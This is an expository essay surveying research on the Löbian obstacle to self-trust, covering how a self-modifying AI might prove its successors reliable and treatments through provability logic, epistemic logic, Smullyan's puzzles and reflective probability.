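To allow for a successor that acts, Weaver weakened the test for acting. The first agent, M₁, must prove that if it acts, its goal is assertible κ₁ times over. If κ₁ were 2, for instance, M₁ would have to prove that if it acts, it is assertible that it is assertible that the agent achieves its goal. The successor, M₂, must pass the same test with κ₂ in place of κ₁, and an axiom states that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Later agents have κ₃, κ₄ and so on, each smaller by one.

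M₁ knows that M₂ will act only on a proof that its action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over. Everything the system proves is assertible, so that proof adds one more layer, making the goal assertible κ₁ times over. M₁ may therefore activate M₂, and M₂ may activate M₃ for the same reason, with all of them using the same system.

A sequence of ordinary natural numbers can't keep decreasing by one forever. But a proof can use only finitely many of the equations, and any finite number of them can hold together if κ₁ is large enough, so the equations don't lead to a contradiction. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

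The drawback is that the agents now act on a proof that their goal is assertible to an indefinite degree, rather than a proof that they will achieve it, and it isn't clear how useful that is. The rule also doesn't stop procrastination. If M₁ can use its permission to activate M₂, then M₂ can use its own to activate M₃, and so on, without any agent ever pressing the button.

### An operating system that replaces itself

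Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built part of a repair in software. They described a second copy of higher-order logic (HOL) inside HOL4, a program that checks HOL proofs, and wrote tools that prove, in the outer HOL, statements of the form "if the inner HOL proves P, then P".

By Gödel's theorem, the outer HOL needs an assumption that the inner one lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the usual operations on smaller sets can't reach it. With a set of that size, the outer HOL can construct a collection of sets in which all the axioms of the inner HOL are true, so whatever the inner HOL proves is also true there. For each sentence P, the tools also prove that P means the same inside the collection as outside.

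One example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. The simplest safe design accepts a new version only if the installer is unchanged and the version comes with a proof that it protects the file. The designer then has to establish only once that the proof checker is reliable. But this design rules out improvements to the installer, just as Yudkowsky's separate test for checkers had to keep some parts of a Gödel machine fixed.

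To allow such changes, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version of parametric polymorphism that they call model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and all the later versions it permits, protect the file for t updates. The system installs v only if someone provides a proof of this statement:

For every t, if there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, then Safe(t, v).

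The outer HOL can prove that if this is provable and there are t + 1 such cardinals, then Safe(t, v) is true. So the current version is safe for t + 1 updates, one to install v and t afterwards. Trusting the proof requires one extra cardinal, but the current version also has one more update ahead of it than v does, so the number of cardinals still matches the number of updates. The new version can require the same of its own successors.

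The designer still has to assume, before the first version runs, that there are t inaccessible cardinals for every t, because the system itself can't justify this. Set theorists often work with the stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists, which would be enough.

The work also revealed problems that earlier theory had not. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) names HOL's type variables, which stand for arbitrary types of object, as the most important source of these problems. For example, in one natural attempt at repeated self-trust, the tools require a type to be smaller than itself.

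The software contained no agent and no self-replacing operating system. MIRI announced that toy agents in HOL would come next. Fallenstein and Kumar also hoped to build a version of HOL that could replace its own proof checker. An existing prover, Milawa, accepts a new checker only if given a proof that the old one could already prove everything the new one can. This requirement is close to Wei Dai's condition for Gödel machines. With the new method, it would be enough to prove that the new checker accepts only true statements, so the new checker could be stronger than the old one.

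Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three assessments of this work, collected while the foundation was considering MIRI's research. The outside reviewer believed this was the first system to support an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic on a computer, and estimated that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project straight away. But the reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any real self-updating program, and did not seem to have written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need.

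### Whether real AI systems face the obstacle

The two reviewers from Open Philanthropy's staff admired the paper but doubted that it addressed a real danger. One called it the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but less promising than usual as safety research. This reviewer expected AI systems to reason mainly by heuristics, and thought there were easier solutions even for an AI based on proofs. A designer could add self-trust axioms to any finite depth, as with T₇, or let the AI improve individual components as long as each kept certain weak properties. The other reviewer thought the obstacle probably wouldn't arise for a reasoner that judges its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use.

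The reviewers' point about finite depth seems right in practice, since it is hard to see how a machine would exhaust 10¹⁰⁰ rewrites. The case for studying the obstacle therefore depends on whether we can learn something from it about trust that also applies to other kinds of reasoner.

Yudkowsky made roughly this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. He conceded that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and compared it to a description of a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from Deep Blue, but someone who can't give one is confused about chess. In the comments he added that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to a safe AI.

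One commenter objected that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly turn out to be irrelevant. The commenter asked why this model was better than treating a self-improving AI as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, or as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that he would also be interested in a paper on how one economy could build another while preserving its basic prices. In his view, a formal model is worth having at the start because people can then say exactly what it fails to do.

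He named two such failures himself, and the paper solves neither, even partly. The first concerns probability. A proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, so an agent can check the proof its suggester offers and ignore everything else. But new evidence can overturn a probabilistic argument, so an agent that checks only the argument in front of it may be misled by what the suggester left out. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that he didn't show such agents would approve successors like themselves.

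The second failure concerns limited computing power, which prevents an agent from finding the best possible successor. The agent therefore needs some other standard for approving one. Yudkowsky thought that accepting any successor that is good enough was too weak a standard, and that Schmidhuber's rule, which accepts a rewrite if it beats carrying on as before, left too much unspecified.

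## A reasoner that believes its own beliefs are true

Löb's proof works for any reading of □ that meets the derivability conditions, not just "it is provable that". If "I believe that" also meets them, the difficulty isn't confined to machines that act only on proofs.

The logician Raymond Smullyan took up this question in his puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987). Many of the puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor who knows this meets a native who tells her, "You will never believe that I am a knight."

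Suppose the visitor has no false beliefs. Then the native is a knight. If he were a knave, his statement would be false, so she would come to believe that he is a knight. That belief would be false, but she has no false beliefs. We can work this out, but the visitor can't, because she doesn't know that all her beliefs are true. She never comes to believe that he is a knight, just as he said.

Now suppose she does assume that her beliefs are true. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every P, she believes "if I believe P, then P is true". A conceited visitor can follow our argument and conclude that the native is a knight. But he said that she would never believe this, so his statement is false and he is a knave. She would not have reached this false belief without assuming that her beliefs are true.

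Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, find a similar conflict for AI systems. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. Under their strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once.

### Which properties of belief reproduce Löb's proof

Another of Smullyan's visitors has rheumatism and hopes that the island's mineral baths will cure it. Her doctor has told her that if she believes the cure will work, it will. She trusts the doctor, but she has no evidence that the cure works and no reason to think she will ever believe that it does. Then a native tells her that if she ever believes he is a knight, the cure will work. She reasons:

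1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, that if I believe he is a knight, the cure will work.
2. I will also believe that I believe he is a knight.
3. From these two beliefs, I will conclude that the cure will work.
4. My doctor told me that if I believe this, the cure will work.
5. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he said, so he is a knight.
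6. I now believe that he is a knight, so by line 5 the cure will work.

This is Löb's proof with "believe" in place of "prove". "The native is a knight" replaces the self-referential sentence L, and the doctor's promise is the self-trust implication for a single sentence. If the doctor is right, the visitor's new belief is true and the cure works, much as two copies of FairBot do cooperate. But if the visitor had started with "if I believe that Santa Claus exists, he exists", the same steps would have led her to believe in Santa Claus.

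Smullyan's general version of the proof relies on four properties of a reasoner's beliefs:

- She believes every truth of elementary logic, and if she believes P and "if P, then Q", she believes Q. She also knows that she draws such conclusions.
- If she believes P, she believes that she believes P.
- She believes that she has the previous property.
- For every Q, there is some P such that she believes "P is true if and only if believing P would make Q true", or in symbols P ↔ (BP → Q), where BP means "I believe P".

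The native's statement gave the visitor the last property for only one Q, "the cure will work". Smullyan calls a reasoner reflexive if she has that property for every Q. On an island he names after Löb, a visitor who believes the rules becomes reflexive, because for each Q some native tells her that if she ever believes he is a knight, Q is true. By the diagonal lemma, anyone who accepts ordinary arithmetic and can describe her own beliefs as a set of sentences is reflexive without visiting any island. If a reflexive reasoner with the other three properties believes "if I believe Q, then Q", she therefore believes Q. If she is also conceited, she believes this conditional for every Q, so she believes everything.

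People don't meet these conditions. Smullyan admits that believing every truth of elementary logic would take something like immortality, and people often fail to notice what they believe. These limits may be why nobody who trusts their own beliefs ends up reasoning that Santa Claus exists. They would give a seed AI little protection, because it can read its own memory and so may know very well what it believes. The visitor can also still go wrong about the native who said "you will never believe that I am a knight", because the mistake takes only a few lines of logic.

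More importantly, ordinary self-trust is weaker than conceit. *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* describes it as the belief that "things I believe are probably true", whereas the conceited reasoner believes that all her beliefs are true. If "you must trust yourself" requires this stronger belief, a reflexive reasoner with the other three properties can comply only by believing everything.

### Standard logics of knowledge and belief

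Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe agents with logics in which KP means "the agent knows P" and BP means "the agent believes P". The agent knows or believes every theorem of the logic and draws every conclusion that follows. The best-known logics add some of these axioms:

- Truth: KP → P.
- Positive introspection: KP → KKP, or the same with B.
- Negative introspection: ¬KP → K¬KP, or the same with B. An agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.
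- Belief consistency: the agent doesn't believe a contradiction.

These logics are consistent as long as their sentences can't refer to themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that they become inconsistent once we add sentences like Smullyan's P ↔ (BP → Q). Ahrenbach thinks a model of a human-like agent has to include such sentences, since people can understand ones like "if I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".

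| Logic | Describes | Axiom that lets Löb's proof through | Axiom it then conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | negative introspection, which with truth implies positive introspection | truth |
| S4 | knowledge | positive introspection | truth |
| KD45 | belief | positive introspection | belief consistency |

In S4 and S5, the truth axiom is the self-trust implication for every sentence. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every sentence, and the truth axiom implies that every sentence is true.

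KD45 has no axiom that beliefs are true, because beliefs can be false. But it does have an axiom that beliefs are consistent, which is equivalent to self-trust about contradictions, the implication that if the agent believes a contradiction, the contradiction is true. The derivation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem uses the same equivalence. The agent believes the consistency axiom, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction, which that same axiom rules out.

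Ahrenbach would rather give up introspection than the truth axiom or belief consistency. Without the truth axiom, an agent could know something false, which almost no philosopher would accept. The logic would also stop being a standard for thinking well if it dropped belief consistency, and would instead describe how confused people think.

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop both kinds of introspection, for knowledge and for belief. An agent can then know something without knowing that it knows it. Each logic instead puts a condition on belief. In one, an agent believes P only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know P. The other requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know P. Ahrenbach considered requiring the agent to believe that it knows P, but this would bring back positive introspection for belief, and he thought it would make the agent overconfident.

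On this account, an agent doesn't have to affirm that its beliefs are true, but it must not hold a belief while dismissing it as false. This is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough for the agent to approve a copy of itself, which requires some positive reason to think the copy will be right.

The replacements also fail to remove the inconsistency for knowledge. Let P be the sentence "the agent does not know P". If the agent knows P, then by the truth axiom P is true, so the agent doesn't know P. Therefore the agent doesn't know P. This is P itself, so we have proved P. The agent knows whatever the logic proves, so it knows P, which is a contradiction.

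This argument doesn't use introspection, and both replacements keep everything it does use, so they block Löb's theorem but not this shorter route to the same problem. Smullyan had already made the point in 1987, when he showed that no native could say "You will never *know* that I am a knight" to a logical visitor who believes the rules of the island. *Languages with Self Reference II* had also concluded that treating belief as an operator, as modal logics do, loses its apparent advantage over treating it as a property of sentences once the language allows self-reference.

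One way to avoid the problem is to keep the truth axiom but not let the agent know every instance of it. Everything the agent knows is then true, but the agent doesn't know this in general. Peano arithmetic (PA) is in that position if it is sound, and so is the visitor who has no false beliefs but doesn't know it.

### Trusting a rule

Yudkowsky drew practical advice from Löb's theorem in his essay *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, published on 19 August 2008. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, a later discussion thread about the essay, we should trust a thought because a trustworthy rule produced it, not because we think it.

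He illustrated this with three calculators. The first is an ordinary one, which adds 2 and 3 and displays 5. The second is built to display the answer to "What do I display when someone presses 2 + 3?" Whatever it displays is correct, so it could just as well display 54. The third works out what the first calculator displays, perhaps by simulating its transistors, and so displays 5.

The third calculator is like PA with an added axiom that whatever PA proves is true. The second is like a system with an axiom that whatever *this* system proves is true. Nobody has any experience with the self-trusting system, though both may look like small extensions of PA. People have used PA for a long time without finding a false theorem, but that record is not evidence about a system with a different axiom.

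The advice avoids Löb's theorem if the rule covers only some of the reasoner's beliefs. An accountant can believe that long division always gives the right answer, because she has reasons for this that don't come from long division. But if the rule covers everything she believes, then "whatever this rule produces is true" is itself something the rule has produced. If her beliefs also have the four properties on Smullyan's list, she will believe every statement.

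So the reasoner has to keep the rule narrow, and then she can ask why she trusts whatever led her to accept it. Yudkowsky wrote that people are too reflective to avoid asking why they trust their framework, and that naming an ultimate framework would only invite the same question about it.

The advice therefore moves the question to the rule. I think this is still useful, because questions about a particular rule often have informative answers. The accountant, for example, can check long division by multiplying. On this view, an agent needs grounds for each rule it relies on but doesn't have to endorse all its beliefs at once. A seed AI could use the advice to trust a calculator or an older version of its prover. But a copy that reasons exactly as the AI does now uses all of the AI's rules, including the ones it used to judge the others.

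### Whether accepting a theory commits one to its soundness

Yudkowsky thought it was safe to move from PA to a system that adds the axiom that PA's theorems are true. Some philosophers of mathematics think that anyone who accepts PA is obliged to make this move. Horsten's *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences* traces the idea through Gödel, John Myhill and above all the logician Solomon Feferman. Myhill argued in 1960 that people who spell out their methods of proof in arithmetic thereby commit themselves to the claim that those methods never prove 0 = 1.

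The philosopher Walter Dean named the general form of this idea the implicit commitment thesis. The thesis is that if you are justified in believing a mathematical theory S, you ought to accept the reflection principles for S, such as "if S proves P, then P", on the same grounds. Horsten takes "ought" to mean that rationality requires it, and "on the same grounds" to mean that you need no further justification.

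This is a bold claim, because a consistent S doesn't imply these principles. It is hard to see how reasons to accept S could, by themselves, also be reasons to accept something S doesn't imply.

Neil Tennant suggested that a reflection principle only expresses a person's willingness to assert whatever S proves. Jeffrey Ketland replied that being true isn't the same as being accepted. Ketland seems right, because willingness to assert the theorems corresponds to the rule that infers P from a proof of □P, which adds no theorems to PA. The implication □P → P does add theorems, so it must express more than willingness.

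Horsten himself answers by distinguishing justification, a warrant for a belief that consists of reasons, from entitlement, a warrant that a person has without needing reasons. For example, a person doing a long calculation is entitled to rely on their memory of the earlier lines. Following the philosophers Tyler Burge and Crispin Wright, Horsten argues that our warrant for reflection principles is more an entitlement than a justification. Anyone who accepts S already trusts it, and someone who reflects on that trust is entitled to turn it into a belief. He finds a hint of this in Feferman's 1962 remark that a reflection principle expresses "a certain trust" in the axioms.

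Dean doubts that there is any such obligation. He points out that reflection principles are equivalent to forms of transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction beyond the natural numbers. Someone who accepts S might reasonably want a separate argument for that much induction. Horsten replies that one of two equivalent statements can be easier to justify, so the reflection principle might be justified first.

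Dean also argues that a person can have a coherent reason to accept a theory without going on to accept its reflection principles. The philosopher Daniel Isaacson, for example, holds that PA contains exactly those truths of arithmetic that we can recognize from our grasp of the natural numbers alone. Isaacson agrees that the reflection principles for PA are true, but to see this we have to read certain complicated formulas about numbers as statements about proofs, which takes us beyond the concept of number. On this view, someone who accepted only PA would not be irrational.

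Horsten finds Dean's objections inconclusive, but he concedes that they raise real questions and that Feferman's "ought" still needs a positive argument. Entitlement alone doesn't seem to provide one. If I am entitled to rely on my memory, I *may* rely on it, but I wouldn't necessarily be irrational to double-check.

A consistent seed AI can't fully satisfy the thesis. Let S be the system of everything it can prove. If it accepted the reflection principles for S, S would include them, and by Löb's theorem S would be inconsistent. The AI can instead follow Myhill. It can read its source code, work out which methods it has been using, and accept that they are sound. But doing so changes its methods, so it satisfies the thesis only for the system it used before.

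### Keeping the belief outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021) accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, but rejects their standard for trust, under which an agent trusts another only if it can prove that the other's conclusions will be true.

Symbols have no meaning by themselves, so to use a logic, an agent also needs a map from formulas to things in its environment. The truth of its conclusions depends on this map. A chess program that doesn't account for castling will sometimes draw false conclusions about a game, even if it follows its rules of inference correctly. According to the essay, the agent's belief in soundness is therefore about the logic and the map together. This belief covers every proof in that logic, whoever found it, so the agent can also rely on other agents' proofs.

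A commenter objected that the original logic, L, and the extra belief together amount to a stronger logic, L′. The agent trusts proofs in L but has no corresponding belief about L′, so it can't trust another agent that reasons as it does. The essay's author replied that the other agent doesn't need the extra belief, because it only has to supply proofs in L.

The reply works for the theorem prover with a display, which only supplies lemmas, but it doesn't help with successors. If the AI at the pumping station decides by L′, it can approve a new controller that decides by L, but that controller can't approve a copy of itself. As in the earlier example, each generation uses a weaker system than the last. If the AI decides only by L, its belief that L is sound plays no part in its decisions, and it can't approve even the first controller. The commenter kept asking what the agent would do differently,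 and the author answered that its reasoning wouldn't change.

The author also argued that an agent's language can't describe the map that gives the language its meaning. The commenter agreed that this is true of L, but pointed out that a stronger logic can describe the map for L, using a method developed by the logician Alfred Tarski.

The essay seems right about people. Engineers take arithmetic for granted when they design a bridge, and nobody expects them to prove it sound first. For them, "An agent must trust its own reasoning" describes what they already assume whenever they act on a conclusion. But an AI deciding whether to build a copy of itself needs an assumption it can use in making that decision. The essay's best suggestion is that the agent should start out less than certain that its logic is sound and test that belief against its environment. After a failure, it can change the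 logic, the map or its confidence in them. Such an agent no longer claims that its proofs are always right, and it needs a way to calculate with the weaker claim that they usually are.

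## A reasoner that gives its own conclusions a probability

Bayes' theorem is the obvious tool for an AI that assumes its proofs are usually right. Suppose the AI at the pumping station wants to know whether a new controller program could ever open both valves at once. Let P be the sentence "The controller never opens both valves at once." The AI starts by giving P a probability of 0.5, then gives its prover an hour to look for a proof. If P is true, the AI expects the prover to report a proof within the hour one time in five, because most proofs take longer to find. If P is false, a bug might still produce such a report one time in a thousand.

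The prover reports a proof. The probability of P is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.1 / 0.1005 ≈ 0.995

The prover misses most true statements, but this hardly weakens a report as evidence, because a report is still 200 times as likely if P is true as if it is false. If the hour had passed without a report, the probability would have fallen only to about 0.44. The probability the AI gave P at the start matters more than the prover's misses. If that had been 0.01, the same report would have raised it only to about 0.67.

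The AI has treated its prover's output as strong evidence without ever asserting □P → P, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

The remaining doubt can build up, though. Suppose each of 100 controllers approves the next one based on such a report, and each approval has a 0.995 chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. For the whole chain to have a 0.995 chance of being right, each approval could be wrong only about once in 20,000 times. Adding a second prover would achieve this if its errors were independent of the first one's. The two reports together would be 40,000 times as likely if P were true as if P were false, which would leave a doubt of about one in 40,000.

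Both calculations make the strong assumption that failures are independent. If all the controllers share one design, and the only risk is a 0.005 chance that the design has a fatal bug, the whole chain is as reliable as a single link, but a second prover with the same design does not reduce the risk.

### Why probability theory doesn't allow this

Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about P, because P is a statement about what a program does. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, show the problem with the sentence "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7." If the sentence is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires a sentence to be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2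 must also be certain about the digit. If the sentence is false, the same argument applies to its negation. Either way, the reasoner cannot start at 0.5, or at the more sensible 0.1.

The other numbers in the example have the same problem. The prover is also a program, so its report after an hour follows from its code and input. A reasoner certain of all logical truths would know the report in advance, apart from the risk of a hardware fault, and learn nothing from it.

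Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two reasons why someone might not know what a computer will output. The input may depend on a coin toss the person didn't see, or the person may know the input and the program but not have worked out the answer. Bayes' theorem deals with the first kind of uncertainty, which only observation can remove. More thinking can remove the second kind, but probability theory doesn't describe how beliefs should change while someone is thinking.

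The statistician I. J. Good recognized the problem by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested applying the rule about implications only once the reasoner has proved the implication. This permits doubt about the digit of π but doesn't determine how much. A reasoner could, for no reason, give the digit a 99 per cent chance of being a 7 without breaking any rule.

A further difficulty is that an AI can't compute *coherent* probabilities, which are ones that respect all of logic. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* points out that no computable probability distribution is coherent with respect to first-order logic, the logic that PA uses. If a program could compute coherent probabilities for the sentences of PA, we could go through the sentences in order, adding either each sentence or its negation to PA, whichever was more probable given our earlier choices. This would give us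 a program that lists consistent axioms that settle every question of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as Rosser strengthened it, rules out such a program.

A theory of this kind of doubt therefore cannot be both coherent and computable. The first serious attempt to include self-trust in such a theory gave up computability.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a reasoner can have coherent probabilities and also know, almost exactly, what they are. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in a theorem by Alfred Tarski. The theorem prevents arithmetic from having a formula for "is true", but a language can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

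Write Pr(A) for the probability that the reasoner actually gives to A, and Pr('A') for the expression that the reasoner uses, in its own language, to refer to that probability. The natural demand is that the reasoner should be certain of every true statement of the form "my probability for A is between a and b", and of no false ones:

a < Pr(A) < b if and only if Pr(a < Pr('A') < b) = 1

No reasoner can meet this demand, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains. Let G be the sentence "My probability for G is less than 1." If the reasoner gives G a probability less than 1, it must be certain that it does so. But that means being certain of G, so its probability for G is also 1, which is a contradiction. If it instead gives G probability 1, it is certain that its probability for G is less than 1. By the other half of the demand, its probability for G really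 is less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

Christiano and colleagues kept only one direction:

If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < Pr('A') < b) = 1.

This is the reflection condition, and it implies a slightly weaker converse. If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "my probability for A is from a to b, inclusive", then its probability for A is in that range. The two halves differ only in how they treat the endpoints, and this small difference is enough to avoid the contradiction.

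Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you give it 29 per cent, you know it is true, so you should be certain of it. If you give it 31 per cent, it is false, and you should give it 0. The only value left is exactly 30 per cent. The reflection condition makes you certain that your probability is within 0.01 percentage points of 30 per cent, or within any smaller margin, but not that it is exactly 30. You can therefore consistently think there is a 30 per cent chance that your probability is very slightly below 30 per cent.

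That handles one sentence. A reasoner needs probabilities for all sentences at once, including ones that refer to the probabilities of other sentences, and the existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem due to Shizuo Kakutani:

1. Take the set of all coherent ways of assigning probabilities that give the axioms probability 1.
2. For each assignment X, list all the true statements of the form "the probability of A is between a and b" about X.
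3. Match X with every assignment that is certain of everything on the list. These are the assignments with accurate beliefs about X.
4. Find an assignment that is matched with itself. It has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, so it satisfies the reflection condition.

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that step 4 succeeds, provided the matching has no sudden gaps. The 30 per cent sentence illustrates this condition. If X gives the sentence less than 30 per cent, its matches all give it 100. If X gives it more, they all give it 0. If X gives it exactly 30, the list contains only statements such as "between 29.99 and 30.01", which don't settle whether the sentence is true, so the matches can give it any value from 0 to 100, including 30. If the list could also contain "exactly 30", the matches in this last case would all give the sentence 0, and no assignment would match itself.

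### What the 2013 result leaves out

The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to compute them, and no program could compute them because they are coherent. When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said the Löbian obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version and had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent using it.

The limit on self-knowledge seems less serious. The reasoner can be certain that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70 per cent but can't, in general, be certain that it is exactly 70 per cent. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant who had worked on the draft was happy to accept this, noting that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between decimal numbers either.

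A more important limit is that the reasoner satisfies the reflection condition without being able to believe, in general, that it does. Suppose it were certain that its probabilities are coherent and satisfy the condition for every sentence. Take G again, "My probability for G is less than 1." The reasoner could argue as follows:

- Suppose I give G less than 1.
- By the reflection condition, I am then certain that I give G less than 1.
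- That is what G states, so I am certain of G. This contradicts the supposition.
- So I give G a probability of 1, and G is false.

The reasoner therefore gives G a probability of 0. Because the reflection condition does hold, the reasoner must be certain that its probability for G is below one half. But it has just become certain that this probability is 1.

Lowering the reasoner's confidence doesn't help. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any reasoner satisfying the condition must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the condition. The research that led to this result was meant to produce a reasoner that gave this claim at least a small probability and could then gain more self-knowledge by repeatedly assuming the claim.

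Decisions are also a problem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an agent that chooses between two options. Option A pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if G is true. Option B pays 5. G is the sentence "My probability for G is less than 0.1", so the agent gives it a probability of 0.1. Option A is then worth 9 on average, so the agent should choose it.

But there are probabilities that satisfy the reflection condition and lead the agent to choose B. The agent is certain that it will choose B, and it believes that if it chose A, G would more likely than not be true. Option A then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as it expected to. The reflection condition doesn't correct the odd belief about A because it restricts only what the agent believes overall, not what it believes on the assumption that it does something it is certain not to do. Another participant had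 run into similar problems and thought it would be hard to require a stronger condition. If the condition also held on the assumption that the agent chose A, then A might no longer be the best choice on that assumption.

Christiano's logic also fails the procrastination test of the agent with the button, according to *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*. The essay describes the failure for a related device, an oracle that answers questions about agents that consult the oracle. Each agent in an endless line presses the button unless it is certain that a later one will. At every step, the oracle can consistently assign probability 1 to a later press, even though no agent ever presses the button. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't prevent this, because every probability in the line is 1.

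### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In April 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to Löb's theorem when "I can prove Q" becomes "I give Q a high probability". The most direct translation would be:

If a system proves "if I give Q at least 90 per cent, then Q", it proves Q.

The same would have to hold for any other threshold above zero. Armstrong showed that Löb's proof doesn't establish this statement, and that the statement is false for any system with modest knowledge of its own probabilities.

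The proof needs substitutes for the three derivability conditions. Two are straightforward. If the system proves A, it also proves that it gives A a probability arbitrarily close to 1. And if it gives "A implies B" a probability of at least 99 per cent and A at least 95 per cent, it gives B at least 94 per cent, because the doubts of at most 1 and 5 per cent add up to at most 6. The substitute for inner necessitation is weaker than the original, because Christiano's approach requires a small error in what the system believes about its own probabilities. If the system gives A at least 90 per cent, it is almost certain that it gives A at least 89.9 per cent, or 89.99, but not that it gives A at least 90.

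Let L be equivalent to "if I give L at least 90 per cent, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's steps then lead to "if I give L at least 90.1 per cent, then Santa Claus exists". In the original proof the corresponding line was L itself, so the system had proved L and could finish. Here the line is weaker than L, because it doesn't cover probabilities from 90 to 90.1 per cent. The gap can be as small as we like, but the proof can't continue unless it is zero.

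The failure of one proof doesn't rule out a cleverer one, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Let Q be "1 = 2". The system can refute Q, so it can prove that it gives "not Q" a probability of more than 99 per cent. If it can also prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives Q less than 1 per cent. The statement "the system gives Q at least 90 per cent" is then provably false. Since a false statement implies anything, the system can prove "if the system gives Q at least 90 per cent, then Q" without having proved Q.

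This is a real difference from ordinary proof, since a system with probabilities can establish that it doesn't believe a contradiction.

Even with Armstrong's result, the system can't have the implication for every sentence. Let G be "I give G less than 90 per cent", and suppose the system has the implication for G. If it gives G at least 90 per cent, then G is true by the implication but false by what it states. So the system must give G less than 90 per cent, which is what G states, and this proves G. It can then prove that it gives G more than 90 per cent, which is a contradiction. Nobody should want the implication for every sentence anyway, since about one in ten of the things a reasoner believes with 90 per cent confidence ought to be false.

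Armstrong concluded that identical systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin, but noted that this would require computable probabilities, which Christiano's approach doesn't supply.

If a reasoner like Christiano's is certain that Santa Claus doesn't exist, the sentence L amounts to "I give L less than 90 per cent". This is the 30 per cent sentence with a different number, so the reasoner gives L exactly 90 per cent. It never becomes certain of L, so the argument for Santa Claus can't begin.

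Sentences that affirm themselves also behave differently. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a second look at Christiano's paper from 2014, began as an attempt to use a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem to decide whether "This sentence is probably true" is true, as the original theorem had done for Henkin's sentence. The reflection condition doesn't decide it, because a reasoner can consistently give the sentence a probability of 100 per cent, which makes it true, or 0, which makes it false. In either case the reasoner is certain of the probability it has given.

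### Evidence that there is evidence

Kosoy's *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic* (2014) took a more concrete approach, in which a sentence's probability depends on the arguments for and against it. It builds on another LessWrong member's earlier proposal for axioms that might be inconsistent. If the axioms are inconsistent, every sentence has both a proof and a disproof, but one may be much shorter than the other. One can therefore ask how likely a random string of bits is to be a proof of the sentence, given that it is either a proof or a disproof.

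Suppose a sentence has one proof, 10 bits long, and one disproof, 12 bits long. (Real ones would be far longer.) A random string is four times as likely to match the proof as the disproof, so the sentence gets a probability of 0.8.

Kosoy reached the same figure by treating each argument as a spring. A proof pulls the probability q towards 1 and contributes an energy of (1 − q)². A disproof pulls it towards 0 and contributes q². Every bit of an argument's length halves its contribution. In the example, the total energy is proportional to 4(1 − q)² + q², which is smallest when q is 0.8.

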